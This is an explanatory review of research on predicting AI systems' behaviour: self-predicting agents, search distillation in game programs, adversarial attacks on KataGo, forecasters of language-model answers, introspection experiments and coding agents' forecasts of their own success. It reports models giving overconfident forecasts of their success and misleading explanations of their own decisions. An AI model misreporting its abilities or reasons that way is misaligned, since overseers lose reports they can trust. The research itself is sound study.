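*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea to an agent that does not separate itself from its surroundings. Each of the agent's hypotheses describes a whole *universe* and predicts both what the agent will observe and what it will do. The agent's beliefs are a weighted mixture of these hypotheses, and it updates the weights after each observation and each of its own actions.

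If this mixture contains a grain of truth, its probabilities for the entire future, including the agent's own actions, converge on the true ones with probability 1. This holds even if the agent keeps learning and changing, because the true universe includes how it learns. In ordinary emulation, by contrast, old runs become less useful when the simulator changes.

The theory also limits the total error at any finite time. Suppose the true universe is deterministic and has a prior weight of 1/1,024. This universe gives a probability of 1 to everything that actually happens, so the mixture gives the whole history a probability of at least 1/1,024. That probability is the product of the probabilities the mixture gives to what happens at each step. Since 1/1,024 is the product of ten halves, at most ten of the step probabilities can be one half or less, however long the agent runs. For universes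 with randomness, a similar limit applies to the expected total error.

The limit does not restrict when these errors happen. All ten could come on the first ten steps, or one could come years later, when the agent faces its first irreversible decision. The limit is also very loose for complicated universes. In the universal version of the theory, a universe whose shortest description takes a billion bits has a prior weight of about one in 2 to the power of a billion, so the agent could make about a billion such errors.

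### The Twin Prisoner's Dilemma

An agent can act differently if it uses a single model to predict both itself and the world. In the Twin Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent plays one round against an exact copy of itself. In Meulemans and colleagues' version, each player gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets nothing.

An agent with separate models of itself and its surroundings treats its own choice as no evidence of what its opponent will choose. If it thinks the opponent will cooperate with probability q, it expects 2q points from cooperating and 1 + 2q from defecting, so defecting is always one point better.

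For an agent with a single model, its own choice is evidence about which universe it is in. If it is certain that the opponent is a copy that will choose as it does, cooperating is worth 2 and defecting is worth 1, so it cooperates. More generally, if it expects the opponent to match its choice with probability c, cooperating is worth 2c and defecting is worth 3 − 2c, so it cooperates whenever c is above 75%.

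Philosophers disagree about whether this cooperation is rational. Evidential decision theory recommends the action that would be the best news about the world, while causal decision theory considers only what the action causes. A causal theorist would say the agent cannot affect the copy's choice and would gain a point by defecting, whatever the copy does. Meulemans and colleagues adopt the evidential view partly because it allows this kind of cooperation. The evidential view also suits current AI models, which estimate how likely one thing is given another and are hard to use for predicting the effects of an intervention.

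The evidential calculation depends on accurate beliefs about actions the agent doesn't take. An agent that always cooperates has no record of what happens when it defects, so its estimate for defecting comes from its prior, much as a Gaussian process falls back on its prior far from the simulation runs. Convergence doesn't fix this, because it only makes the agent's predictions accurate for the universe it is in. Meulemans and colleagues prove that in repeated games their agents come close to an equilibrium in which each does what is best according to its own beliefs. They need further conditions to show that this behaviour is also best given the true relationship between the agents.

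Linking the two models can also speed up learning. Suppose 1,024 policies are equally likely for an agent and for its opponent. If the agent treats the two as independent, the true pair has a prior weight of about one in a million, and the limit on serious errors is 20. If it knows that both follow the same policy, the limit falls to 10. Meulemans and colleagues caution that this is only an upper limit, so the actual number of errors may not fall.

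### Comparison with emulation

| | Main assumption | Guarantee | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process | The kernel is right | An error bar for each prediction after any number of runs | About a second for one matrix factorisation with 2,000 runs |
| Logical inductor | The theorem prover's axioms are consistent | No efficient trader can exploit the prices | A program exists but is far too slow to use |
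| Reflective oracle | Every program can consult the same oracle | Programs can predict each other without contradiction | Guesses that converge at an unknown rate |
| Embedded universal agent | A grain of truth | Predictions converge, with a limit on total error at any time | Guesses that converge at an unknown rate, if built with a reflective oracle |

The kernel and the grain of truth have similar roles, since in both cases the prior must allow for the truth. A scientist makes a narrow assumption, gets error bars from as few as ten runs, and uses new runs to check whether the assumption was reasonable. The formal theories make much weaker assumptions by considering an enormous range of hypotheses, which is why they need so much time and computation.

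To be useful to a real agent, the formal theories would need three things that emulation already has: an error estimate for the next prediction, a way to test that estimate, and a rule for choosing which computation to do next. Emulation lacks a standard way to model a simulator that reads the emulator's predictions. The formal theories suggest making the simulator's response to those predictions continuous or allowing some randomness. They also show that the candidate models must include one of an agent that uses the self-model.

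Researchers could also check emulators with programs that look for inconsistencies, as traders do. If separate emulators gave an agent a 70% chance of refusing a request and a 50% chance of complying with it, a simple program could detect that the probabilities add up to more than 100%, even if it couldn't identify which was wrong.

Some of the recent results could apply to smaller systems. Meulemans and colleagues' limit on total error holds for any list of universes that includes the true one, even a list short enough for a computer to handle. For instance, an agent could start with 1,000 equally weighted candidate models of itself and update the weights after each decision.

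The true model would probably not be among the 1,000 candidates, but part of the guarantee survives. The mixture always gives the agent's record at least 1/1,000 of the probability that the best candidate gives it. That fraction, roughly the chance of guessing ten coin tosses in a row, limits how much accuracy the agent loses by not knowing in advance which candidate is best, and it does not shrink as the record grows. The limit follows from arithmetic and holds even if the agent reacts to its own forecasts. But if all 1,000 candidates predict poorly, the mixture may too, so the agent would still have to test its predictions on new decisions.

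## Can a trained network predict what an AI system will do?

A trained network can predict some of what an AI system will do, with far less computation than running the system again. It predicts best on cases like those in its training data. Game-playing programs have used such networks since 2017 to predict the results of their own searches. In 2026, one group trained a network to predict whether a language model would repeat its answer, and another trained networks to predict a language model's average internal activity before it began to answer. Neither group measured the coverage of its predictions.

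### Programs that predict their own search

AlphaZero, a program from the company DeepMind, learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by playing against itself. Before each move it carries out a tree search, which explores possible moves, the replies to them, and so on. A neural network guides the search through two outputs. The *policy* gives each legal move a probability, and the *value* estimates the final result of the game from a given position. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, describe a training cycle with four steps:

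1. The search tries moves that have a high policy probability or that have led to positions with a high value. It tries the most promising moves most often.
2. Each move's share of the tries becomes the target for the policy. The result of the finished game becomes the target for the value.
3. Training adjusts the network to bring both outputs closer to their targets.
4. The next search uses the adjusted network.

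The policy's training error is −Σ π(a) log p(a), where π(a) is the share of the search's tries that went to move a and p(a) is the probability the policy gives that move. Suppose the search tried one move 600 times and another 200 times. A policy that matches those shares, 75% and 25%, has the lowest possible error, 0.56. An even split has an error of 0.69, and an overconfident policy of 99% and 1% has an error of 1.16.

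In emulation terms, the search is the simulator, a completed search from one position is a run, and the policy is the emulator. The search corrects the policy, because a move that the policy gives a high probability gets fewer tries once it starts leading to bad positions. The policy's probabilities predict how the search will divide its tries, but they have no error bar to show how far off that prediction might be. Because the simulator contains the emulator, every improvement to the network changes the search that the network has to predict, and old runs go out of date.

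*Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (Anthony, Tian and Barber, 2017) tested the two halves of a similar cycle separately on the board game Hex. It began with a search that used no network and played out 10,000 simulated games per move. A network trained on 100,000 of the search's decisions chose a different move from the search 48% of the time. Yet after training on 300,000 more, the network won 87 of 162 games against the search without searching. A wrong prediction often does little harm, because the search's second choice may be almost as good as its first.

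They then used the network to guide the search. Each move's score received a bonus of 100p/(n + 1), where p is the network's probability for the move and n is how many times the search has tried it. For a move with a probability of 0.3, the bonus is 30 at first, 0.3 after 99 tries and 0.03 after 999. The search therefore starts with the moves the network rates as most probable and later chooses moves based on the results of the simulated games. The guided search beat the original in 97% of games, although running the network halved its speed. Doubling the original search's simulations raised its win rate to only 56%.

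A network may learn only part of what its search does. *When Search Teaches Style* (2025) describes programs that learned from a search with extra guidance towards forced defensive moves. With the guidance off during play, the trained network found these moves 26% of the time in the board game Gomoku, compared with 14% for a network trained without it. In Go, the figures were 34% and 0.6%. Turning the guidance back on during play raised the trained network's rate to nearly 100% in both games.

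The cycle can also stall. According to *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026), a network improves little when it trains on short searches that mostly repeat its first choice. *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement* (2023) reports that searching improves the policy only if the value estimates are accurate enough. Otherwise, errors in the estimates affect the targets for later training, as *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (2026) notes.

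### When the network misleads the search

Leela Chess Zero is an open-source chess program trained the same way as AlphaZero. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) found 8,648 puzzles in which an intermediate layer of its network ranked the winning move first but the final policy did not. On each puzzle, they then ran the search used in Leela's training. On average, 93% of the search's tries went to the winning move, while the policy gave that move a probability of only 17%.

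The winning move often began a sacrifice, and the policy favoured safer moves. When Sandmann and colleagues weakened this tendency inside the network, it solved 72% of the puzzles. Such positions had probably never come up in training, so the policy's error looks like a failure of extrapolation. Leela can still recover by searching, because its value output rises from an average winning chance of 22% before the winning move to 76% after it.

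Searching helps much less when the value is wrong too. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an opponent to exploit KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. The opponent lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captures it. KataGo is often more than 99% confident of winning until just before the capture. The opponent plays poorly otherwise and loses to human amateurs. Its results depended on how many positions KataGo searched per move:

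| Positions searched per move | Games won by the opponent |
|---|---|
| No search | 100% |
| 4,096 | 97% |
| 1 million | 82% |
| 10 million | 72% |

The last two figures come from 50 games each. Searching 10 million positions takes over an hour per move on a powerful home computer.

These failures show that a correction is less reliable when it depends on the emulator it is meant to correct. KataGo's search evaluates positions with the same network that guides it, so it can miss the network's mistakes unless it searches far enough ahead to reach the capture. In delayed acceptance and speculative decoding, the final check does not depend on the emulator, so the emulator's errors only waste time.

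Adding examples of the failure to the training data fixed particular attacks but did not remove the underlying weakness. From December 2022, KataGo's developer started 0.08% of the network's training games from positions with such rings. Five months later, the original opponent won only 6% of games against the new network playing without search. But after more training, the opponent won 47% of games against the same network searching 4,096 positions per move. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that a later opponent won 56% of games against a May 2024 version searching 65,536 positions per move.

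Wang and colleagues' opponents also had to predict KataGo's replies. They could use KataGo's policy alone or run its full search for every predicted reply, which multiplied the computation by the number of positions KataGo searched. An earlier opponent, which tricked KataGo into passing too soon, won 88% of games using the full search and 15% using the policy alone when KataGo searched eight positions per move. For the ring attack, using the full search brought no improvement when KataGo searched up to 128 positions. A rough prediction of another system's reasoning can be enough if further reasoning would not change the behaviour that matters.

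### Predicting whether a model will repeat its answer

Language models usually generate text partly at random, so the same prompt can lead to different answers. In *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task*, Levy, Goldberg and Stickland (2026) trained networks called *Behavior Forecasters* to predict this variation from a single run. Each forecaster starts as a copy of the model it will predict, the target model. It takes in one prompt with the target model's reasoning and answer, then predicts in a single pass, without generating any reasoning of its own.

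The researchers trained separate forecasters to predict two quantities:

- **Rerun consistency** is the probability that another run would give the same answer. They ran the target model ten times on each prompt. If seven runs answered "true", the label for each of those seven was 6/9, or 0.67, because six of the other nine runs agreed with it.
- **Counterfactual sensitivity** is how much the answer depends on one part of the prompt, such as a sentence of evidence. They removed that part, ran the model ten more times, and measured the fall in the answer's frequency as a share of its original frequency. If an answer appeared in nine of ten runs before the removal and three of ten after it, the label was (0.9 − 0.3)/0.9, or 0.67. They used only prompts on which at least 70% of the original runs agreed.

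The target models were OLMo-3-7B-Think and Qwen3.5-2B, two small reasoning models. Their prompts came from FEVEROUS (judging whether evidence supports a factual claim), RuleTaker (logic puzzles) and TreeCut (maths problems, used only with OLMo). For comparison, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 read the same runs and did the same prediction tasks without training on the labels. The table shows how well each system ranked the cases, where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 means the ranking was unrelated to the truth.

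| Target model and quantity | Behavior Forecaster | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo, rerun consistency | 0.57 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| OLMo, counterfactual sensitivity | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| Qwen, rerun consistency | 0.74 | 0.22 | 0.27 |
| Qwen, counterfactual sensitivity | 0.65 | 0.42 | 0.52 |

The forecasters ranked the cases best in every row, using less than 1/10,000 of the estimated computation of the larger models. OLMo did worse than both the forecasters and the larger models when asked to predict its own runs. However, the forecaster's advantage varied between datasets. For OLMo's rerun consistency, the forecaster scored 0.63 on the logic puzzles, where neither larger model exceeded 0.25. On the factual claims, Claude Opus 4.6 did slightly better than the forecaster (0.61 to 0.58), and on the maths problems the forecaster scored only 0.14.

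Levy and colleagues also changed one part of the method at a time, using OLMo:

| Version of the forecaster | Rerun consistency | Counterfactual sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Main version | 0.57 | 0.72 |
| Without the reasoning text | 0.32 | 0.71 |
| Starting from random weights | 0.48 | 0.53 |
| Training only the final prediction layers | 0.48 | 0.25 |

They say that removing the reasoning text substantially hurts both predictions. Their figures support this for rerun consistency, but accuracy in predicting counterfactual sensitivity barely changed when the rest of the input kept its usual arrangement. The version with random weights started with no knowledge of language, yet after training it predicted rerun consistency better than GPT-5.4 did. Much of the forecasters' advantage on that task may therefore come from training on labelled examples. Some of it could come from recognising which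 dataset a prompt belongs to, if answers are more stable in one dataset than another.

### Predicting the answer before it begins

A Behavior Forecaster needs one complete run before it can predict the others. *Context-Answer Metamodels* (He and Jiralerspong, 2026) makes its predictions before the target model has written any of its answer. It predicts the model's activations, the numbers that its layers calculate as it processes text. The main target was Qwen3.5-9B, which produces 4,096 activations per token at the layer studied. Each activation is averaged over the whole answer, so the result describes the answer's general character but not the order of its words.

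They ran the model four times on each of 500,000 prompts from real chatbot conversations. They trained several *metamodels* to predict the average activations of the answer from the model's activations as it read the prompt. Some predict only the mean over possible answers, while others also predict how much the answers will vary.

The best measure of the mean predictions is R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predicting the overall average for every prompt. On new prompts from the same collection of conversations, a simple linear formula scored 0.78 and a neural network scored 0.87. The linear formula is the more demanding baseline, and it did better than the neural network when there were few training prompts.

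A metamodel can have a high R² and still fail to predict a particular decision, since the average activations may mostly reflect an answer's topic or format. He and Jiralerspong tested whether the predicted activations contained information about behaviour. They trained simple classifiers to recognise unwanted behaviour, such as deception, from the activations of real answers, then applied these classifiers to the predicted activations. Using the neural network's predictions worked better than predicting the behaviour directly from the prompt's activations in all four categories they tested, although some gains were small. For this test, the metamodels had also trained on prompts from the dataset used to measure the behaviour.

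### Does the predictor need the target's own weights?

Levy and colleagues conclude that a forecaster must start from the target model's own weights to perform well, but a study by He and Jiralerspong found that activations from a different model work almost as well. Using 100,000 training prompts, they ran an older model, Qwen2.5-7B, on each prompt and used its activations to predict the answers of two other models.

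| Model whose answers they predicted | R² from its own activations | R² from Qwen2.5's activations |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.86 | 0.81 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 0.85 | 0.82 |

The two findings are compatible because the studies made different comparisons. Levy and colleagues compared the target's weights only with random ones, so their test shows that earlier training on language helps a forecaster, but not that it has to be the target's own training. A direct test would be to predict OLMo with a forecaster that started from another trained model of similar size.

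The tasks also differ. The average content of an answer depends heavily on the prompt, and any capable language model can work out what the prompt is about. Whether an answer will change on a rerun probably depends more on the target's own weaknesses. He and Jiralerspong's results give this explanation some support. When they predicted how much Qwen3.5's answers would vary, their simpler method overestimated the variance by a factor of 1.5 with Qwen3.5's own activations and 2.2 with Qwen2.5's. But for Gemma 4, predictions were poor with both sources of activations, so using the target's own activations does not always work.

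Both groups needed many runs of the target itself to train their predictors. Another model's weights or activations can replace part of the predictor's input or starting point, but these studies give no evidence that they can replace a record of the target's behaviour.

### The number of runs

Both studies used far more runs than is usual in climate science. The rerun labels for OLMo took about 45,000. The other task needed ten separate runs for every removable part of every prompt. Its 281 test prompts had 16,320 usable parts, so the full set of 5,628 prompts probably took over three million runs. He and Jiralerspong used two million for their main experiment. An emulator of a climate model may need only about a hundred, but it usually has a few dozen numerical inputs, while a prompt can be almost any text.

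This is practical only because running a small language model takes far less time than running a climate simulation. The rerun forecaster saves nine further runs on each new prompt, so it would have to predict about 5,000 prompts to make up for its 45,000 labelled runs, even ignoring the computation for training.

Adding prompts is generally better than repeating runs on the same ones. With 100,000 prompts, He and Jiralerspong raised the neural network's R² only from 0.860 to 0.870 by using 16 runs per prompt instead of four. But repeated runs matter for checking an individual prediction. If an answer has a true recurrence probability of 0.7, a label based on nine other runs has a standard deviation of about 0.15, so an exactly correct forecast could still appear wrong by that much.

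### Error bars

Levy and colleagues' forecasters give a single number with no margin of error, and the researchers measured only correlations. A forecaster that overestimated every probability by 0.2 would have the same correlation as a perfect one. Such a forecaster might be good enough for choosing which answers a person should check first, but not for deciding whether one answer is stable enough to rely on. Split conformal prediction could add intervals using a few hundred held-out prompts. It would need to use only one run from each prompt, because runs on the same prompt are not independent.

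The metamodels that predict variation overestimated it. Their predicted variance was 1.3 to 2.0 times the variance of the real answers, depending on the method and the prompts, so their predicted standard deviation was 14–40% too large. If the predicted mean were exactly right and the answers followed a normal distribution, a 90% interval for one activation would contain 94% to 98% of the answers.

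The extra width may be justified, because the predicted mean is not exactly right in practice and a good interval has to cover that error as well as the variation among the answers. He and Jiralerspong chose the final versions with a multidimensional form of the CRPS, which gives a better score to a forecast whose spread accounts for its error. They did not report coverage, so it is unclear whether the intervals are too wide, too narrow or about right.

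### New kinds of prompt

To test extrapolation, Levy and colleagues trained each forecaster on two datasets and tested it on the third. They then gave it some training on the third dataset and tested it again. The table compares these results with the larger models' scores on the same datasets.

| Quantity and new dataset | No training on it | Some training on it | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
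| Rerun consistency, factual claims | 0.24 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.61 |
| Rerun consistency, logic puzzles | 0.01 | 0.44 | 0.25 | 0.07 |
| Rerun consistency, maths problems | 0.12 | 0.19 | 0.06 | −0.04 |
| Counterfactual sensitivity, factual claims | 0.37 | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.57 |
| Counterfactual sensitivity, logic puzzles | 0.45 | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| Counterfactual sensitivity, maths problems | 0.65 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.78 |

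Without training on the new dataset, the forecaster did worse than both larger models in five of the six rows, so its advantage was mostly limited to the kinds of prompts it was trained on. It did better when the test prompts differed less from its training data, beating both larger models on numerical claims after training only on other kinds of factual claims.

The metamodels built by He and Jiralerspong extrapolated better. The researchers tested them on IFEval, a set of prompts with precise instructions, and WeirdChat, a collection of prompts known to produce unexpected behaviour. The neural network's R² fell from 0.87 on familiar prompts to 0.68 on IFEval and 0.73 on WeirdChat, while the linear formula's fell from 0.78 to 0.50 and 0.61. The predictions were still specific to each prompt. For 95% of the 541 IFEval prompts, the neural network's prediction was closer to that prompt's real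 average than to any other prompt's.

Average activations may be easier to extrapolate than the stability of an answer. The metamodels also trained on half a million varied conversations, while each forecaster in the extrapolation test trained on only two narrow datasets. Some of the metamodels' training prompts may have resembled the test prompts that were meant to be unfamiliar, much as strong Atlantic storms helped a weather model predict storms in the Pacific. As with the storms, researchers could check this by withholding one kind of prompt, such as requests for medical advice, from the training data.

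## Do AI systems know themselves better than an outside observer does?

Language models sometimes predict themselves better than other models can, but the advantage is usually small or open to other explanations. After training, several models predicted their own short answers better than other models could predict those answers. Models are much worse at predicting whether they will finish a task. In one study of three coding agents, always forecasting an agent's average success rate would have been more accurate than using the agent's own forecasts.

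An emulator fitted from outside learns only from inputs and outputs. A model that answers a question about itself uses the same weights that produce its behaviour, so it may have more information. Philosophers call this advantage *privileged access*. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives the example of hunger, which people can notice in themselves without watching their own behaviour. Whether a language model has a similar advantage depends partly on what the outside observer can do.

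### Training models to predict themselves

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, asked models to predict features of their own answers. For example, a model might be asked for the second character of the word it would use to continue a list of animals, or whether it would choose the more wealth-seeking of two options. The model had to predict without writing out any reasoning. The researchers then compared its prediction with the answer it gave to the original prompt in a separate conversation.

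Before training, the models did about as well as a baseline that always guesses the most common answer to each type of question. The researchers then trained each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour from six datasets and tested it on six others. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 32.6% to 49.4%. The researchers also trained other models on the same examples, to see whether an outside observer with the same evidence could do as well.

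| Model whose behaviour they predicted | Accuracy when predicting itself | Accuracy of the other model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 3.1 70B) |

Each model predicted its own behavior better than the other model did, so the difference cannot come from one of them being more capable. Giving the outside model more examples did not close the gap. In a separate test, GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at about 35% after 10,000 examples.

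The researchers also changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, none of which were about GPT-4o. On prompts where its answers changed, GPT-4o's predictions of its own behaviour matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7% of the time. An emulator fitted to the old answers would have kept predicting the old behaviour until someone refitted it.

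The advantage disappeared on other questions. The models did no better than always guessing the most common answer when predicting the sentiment of a film review they would write, the name of a story's main character, or the length of a response. Llama predicted with 74.5% accuracy whether it would change an answer when asked "Are you sure?", but GPT-4o predicted Llama's reaction slightly better, at 76.5%.

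Binder and colleagues suggest that the models simulate themselves, working out the start of their answer internally and then reading off the property they were asked about. This would explain the failures on longer answers, which a model probably can't simulate in a single pass through its layers.

### Do similar models predict each other just as well?

A model resembles itself more than it resembles any other model. Its guesses about how language models behave may therefore fit its own behaviour best, even if it has no special access to itself. GPT-4o and Llama differ in many ways, so comparing them cannot rule this out. A better comparison would use two nearly identical models.

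Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, made this kind of comparison with 21 open models. Some were versions of the same model that differed only in the random numbers used to start their training. The researchers measured each model's preference between two sentences by calculating how much more probable the model's weights made one than the other, and separately by asking the model which was better English.

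If a model has privileged access to itself, its stated preferences should match its own probabilities better than they match those of a very similar model. Song and colleagues found no such effect. Even within a single model, the correlation was at most 0.25, and the match depended on how similar two models were, not on whether they were the same model. A second experiment, on predicting words, gave the same result.

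This does not refute Binder and colleagues, whose models also did poorly before training, but it does show that their experiment lacks a comparison with a model nearly identical to Llama, trained on the same 30,000 examples of Llama's behaviour. If that model predicted Llama almost as well as Llama did, a developer could get the same advantage from any sufficiently similar model. The metamodels built by He and Jiralerspong give some support to this possibility, since they predicted a model's average activity almost as well from another model's activations as from its own.

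### The cost test

Comşa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, proposed a "lightweight" definition of introspection, under which a model introspects if it accurately describes an internal state and that state helped cause the description. In one of their examples, a model inferred its temperature, the setting that controls how random its word choices are, from a sentence it had just written.

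Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, object that this definition is too broad. Suppose a researcher takes a sleeping person's temperature and shows them the thermometer when they wake up. The person can correctly report a fever, but only by reading an instrument that anyone else could read. Song and colleagues propose that a system introspects only if its method of learning about itself is more reliable than any method an outsider could use with the same amount of computation or less.

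On the temperature task, four models nearly always reported a high temperature after writing a "crazy" sentence and a low one after writing a factual sentence, whatever the real setting was. In a second test, they judged their own temperature no better than chance, and no better than other models judged it.

A test that takes computation into account is also natural for somebody building an emulator, although Song and colleagues do not make this connection. An emulator is useful because its error is small enough and it needs less computation than the full simulation. The same standard applies to predictions about a model, whether they come from an outside observer or from the model's own report.

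By this standard, Binder and colleagues' main result shows an advantage in information but not in computation. Predicting the second character of a one-word answer takes about as much computation as giving the answer. Anyone able to run Llama could give it the original prompt, read off the character, and nearly always be right, whereas Llama's own predictions were right 48.5% of the time. Binder and colleagues acknowledge that running the model would be simpler.

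Self-prediction could save a lot of computation when the behaviour is long, as when a model predicts in one word the sentiment of a thousand-word review it would write. But on questions like this, the trained models did no better than always guessing the most common answer.

The test also depends on who the outsider is. A user sees only text, while a developer can run copies of the model, read its activations and train a forecaster on thousands of past answers. A model may have privileged access compared with a user but not with a developer.

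### Noticing changes to its own activations

A more direct test is to change a model's internal state and check whether the model reports the change. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) recorded the pattern of activity that a word such as "dust" produced in a Claude model. Lindsey then added this pattern to the model's activations while asking whether it detected an injected thought. Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept in about 20% of trials with the best settings. In 100 trials with no injection, it never reported an injected thought.

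The model had to report the injection before mentioning the concept, so it could not have inferred the injection from its own words. Someone who saw only the conversation could not have known about the injection either. But a developer with access to the activations could look for the same pattern directly, probably with very little computation.

*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) questions what the model is detecting. In Lindsey's experiment, the trials with an injection were the only ones in which anything unusual happened. Singh and colleagues added a third kind of trial, in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with a concept but its activations were unchanged. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B gave results like Claude's in the original test, but they also often reported the new trials as injections. When the models were given a choice between a manipulated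 prompt and manipulated activations, they could not reliably tell the two apart. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) makes the related criticism that models can notice an injection without being able to identify the concept.

Singh and colleagues could not run the test on Claude, because its activations are not available outside Anthropic. Their results show that passing Lindsey's test is not sufficient evidence of introspection, but they do not show that Claude lacks it.

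They also re-examined experiments in which models learned to predict labels derived from their own activations. In one, Ji-An and colleagues labelled short descriptions of people's actions by where the model's activations fell along a chosen direction as it read them, showed the model some labelled examples, and asked it to label new ones. The model did well, which seemed to show that it could monitor its activations.

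But a simple classifier did at least as well using only the representations of the input words before the model's layers had processed them, so the labels could be predicted from the text alone. When Singh and colleagues used a direction unrelated to the text's meaning, the model's accuracy fell almost to that of always guessing the more common label.

Singh and colleagues argue that privileged access is not enough for introspection in the strong sense, because the model must also represent its own states as states. A simple alarm that goes off when activations become too large could detect tampering accurately without doing this. The distinction matters for theories of mind but not for prediction. Such an alarm could help a self-model widen its error bars under unusual conditions, but with a detection rate of 20% it would miss most cases.

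Lindsey prefers to call the ability that Binder and colleagues studied self-modelling, and to reserve "introspection" for access to current internal states. He thinks models predict themselves better than they predict others because they have access to the concepts they have learned, but that they need not observe their own processing to do so. He describes an earlier case study in which a model's mechanism for recognising whether it knew about a person or thing seemed to be separate from the mechanisms that recalled facts about it. This resembles an emulator more than a self-simulation, because one process predicts whether another will succeed without running it.

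### Do a model's explanations help others predict it?

A model's explanations of its decisions might also contain useful information about it. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 18 models and 7,000 pairs of similar cases. In one dataset, a model judged from a short description whether a patient had heart disease, and explained its answer. Five other models then predicted its answer for a slightly different patient, with and without seeing the explanation.

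The researchers measured the benefit as a share of the largest possible improvement:

(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

An explanation that raises accuracy from 70% to 79% removes 9 of the 30 percentage points of error, a benefit of 30%. The models' explanations gave benefits of 11% to 37%. To check whether the benefits depended on self-knowledge, the researchers replaced each explanation with one written by a model from another family that had given the same answer. The comparison used the three best models from each family.

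| Model family | Benefit from the model's own explanations | Benefit from another model's explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

The models' own explanations were more useful than other models' explanations in every family, even when the other model was stronger. But the other models' explanations gave 88–95% of the same benefit. Without an explanation, the predictors were wrong in roughly a third of cases, so the remaining advantage is probably only about one percentage point of accuracy. Some of that advantage could also come from similarity, because none of the other models was nearly identical to the one it explained.

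Between 5% and 15% of the explanations were so misleading that all five predictors got the next case wrong. In one example, GPT-5.2 let a car continue into four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that its principle was not to take active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve.

The patient descriptions are short lists of features, such as age and type of chest pain, which suit ordinary emulation. The explanations could next be compared with an emulator fitted to a few hundred of the model's past answers. If the emulator predicted the model better, the explanations would have little value for prediction, though they might still help people understand the model.

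### Overconfidence about success

When an agent is deciding what to attempt, the most useful thing it can predict about itself is often whether it will succeed. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models to estimate their probability of solving each of 1,140 short programming tasks before trying it, and every model was overconfident.

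Most models could still rank the tasks by likelihood of success better than chance. The usual measure, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen success received a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. A model that forecasts a 90% chance of success for every task it solves and 80% for every task it fails has a perfect AUROC, but it is badly overconfident if it solves only half the tasks.

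Overconfidence led to poor decisions in a second experiment, where the models could accept or decline contracts that paid $1 for a solved task and cost $1 for a failure. A forecast of a 60% chance of success implies an average gain of 20 cents from accepting, but if the real chance is 40%, accepting loses 20 cents on average. The models' choices were roughly rational given their forecasts, so the poor decisions came mostly from the overconfident forecasts.

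Each model saw nine contracts, one at a time, and the results of those it accepted. It could solve about half of the tasks. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to accept only about half of the contracts, and its profits rose. It had become more cautious, but no better at telling which tasks it could solve. GPT-4.1 barely changed its behaviour and made almost no profit.

In the third experiment, models worked on 499 longer software tasks and made a new forecast after every action. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Their confidence rose quickly on tasks they would solve, but it also rose slowly on tasks they would fail. Only GPT-4o became substantially less overconfident, and models that reasoned before acting did no better than the others.

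*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) studied three newer models on 100 harder software tasks. Separate copies of each model forecast whether the model's attempt would succeed. One copy saw the task before the attempt, another reviewed the finished work, and a third looked for bugs in the finished work before forecasting.

The last two rows of the table compare forecasts by their average squared error, where lower is better. The final row is calculated from the success rates and shows the error from giving the same forecast every time.

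| | GPT-5.2 Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Average forecast before the attempt | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| Average forecast after the attempt | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Average forecast after looking for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| Squared error of the best of these forecasts | 0.31 | 0.51 | 0.26 |
| Squared error of always forecasting the success rate | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.20 |

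The constant forecast, the equivalent of climatology in weather forecasting, does best for all three models. It requires knowing the success rate, which a developer could estimate from a sample of earlier tasks.

Seeing the finished work did not clearly help. All three models had a slightly higher AUROC before the attempt than after it, though with only 100 tasks the differences could be due to chance. A plausible solution may have reassured the reviewers. The models also made many of the same mistakes. Before the attempts, all three predicted the same outcome on 87% of tasks, but only 13% of these shared predictions were right.

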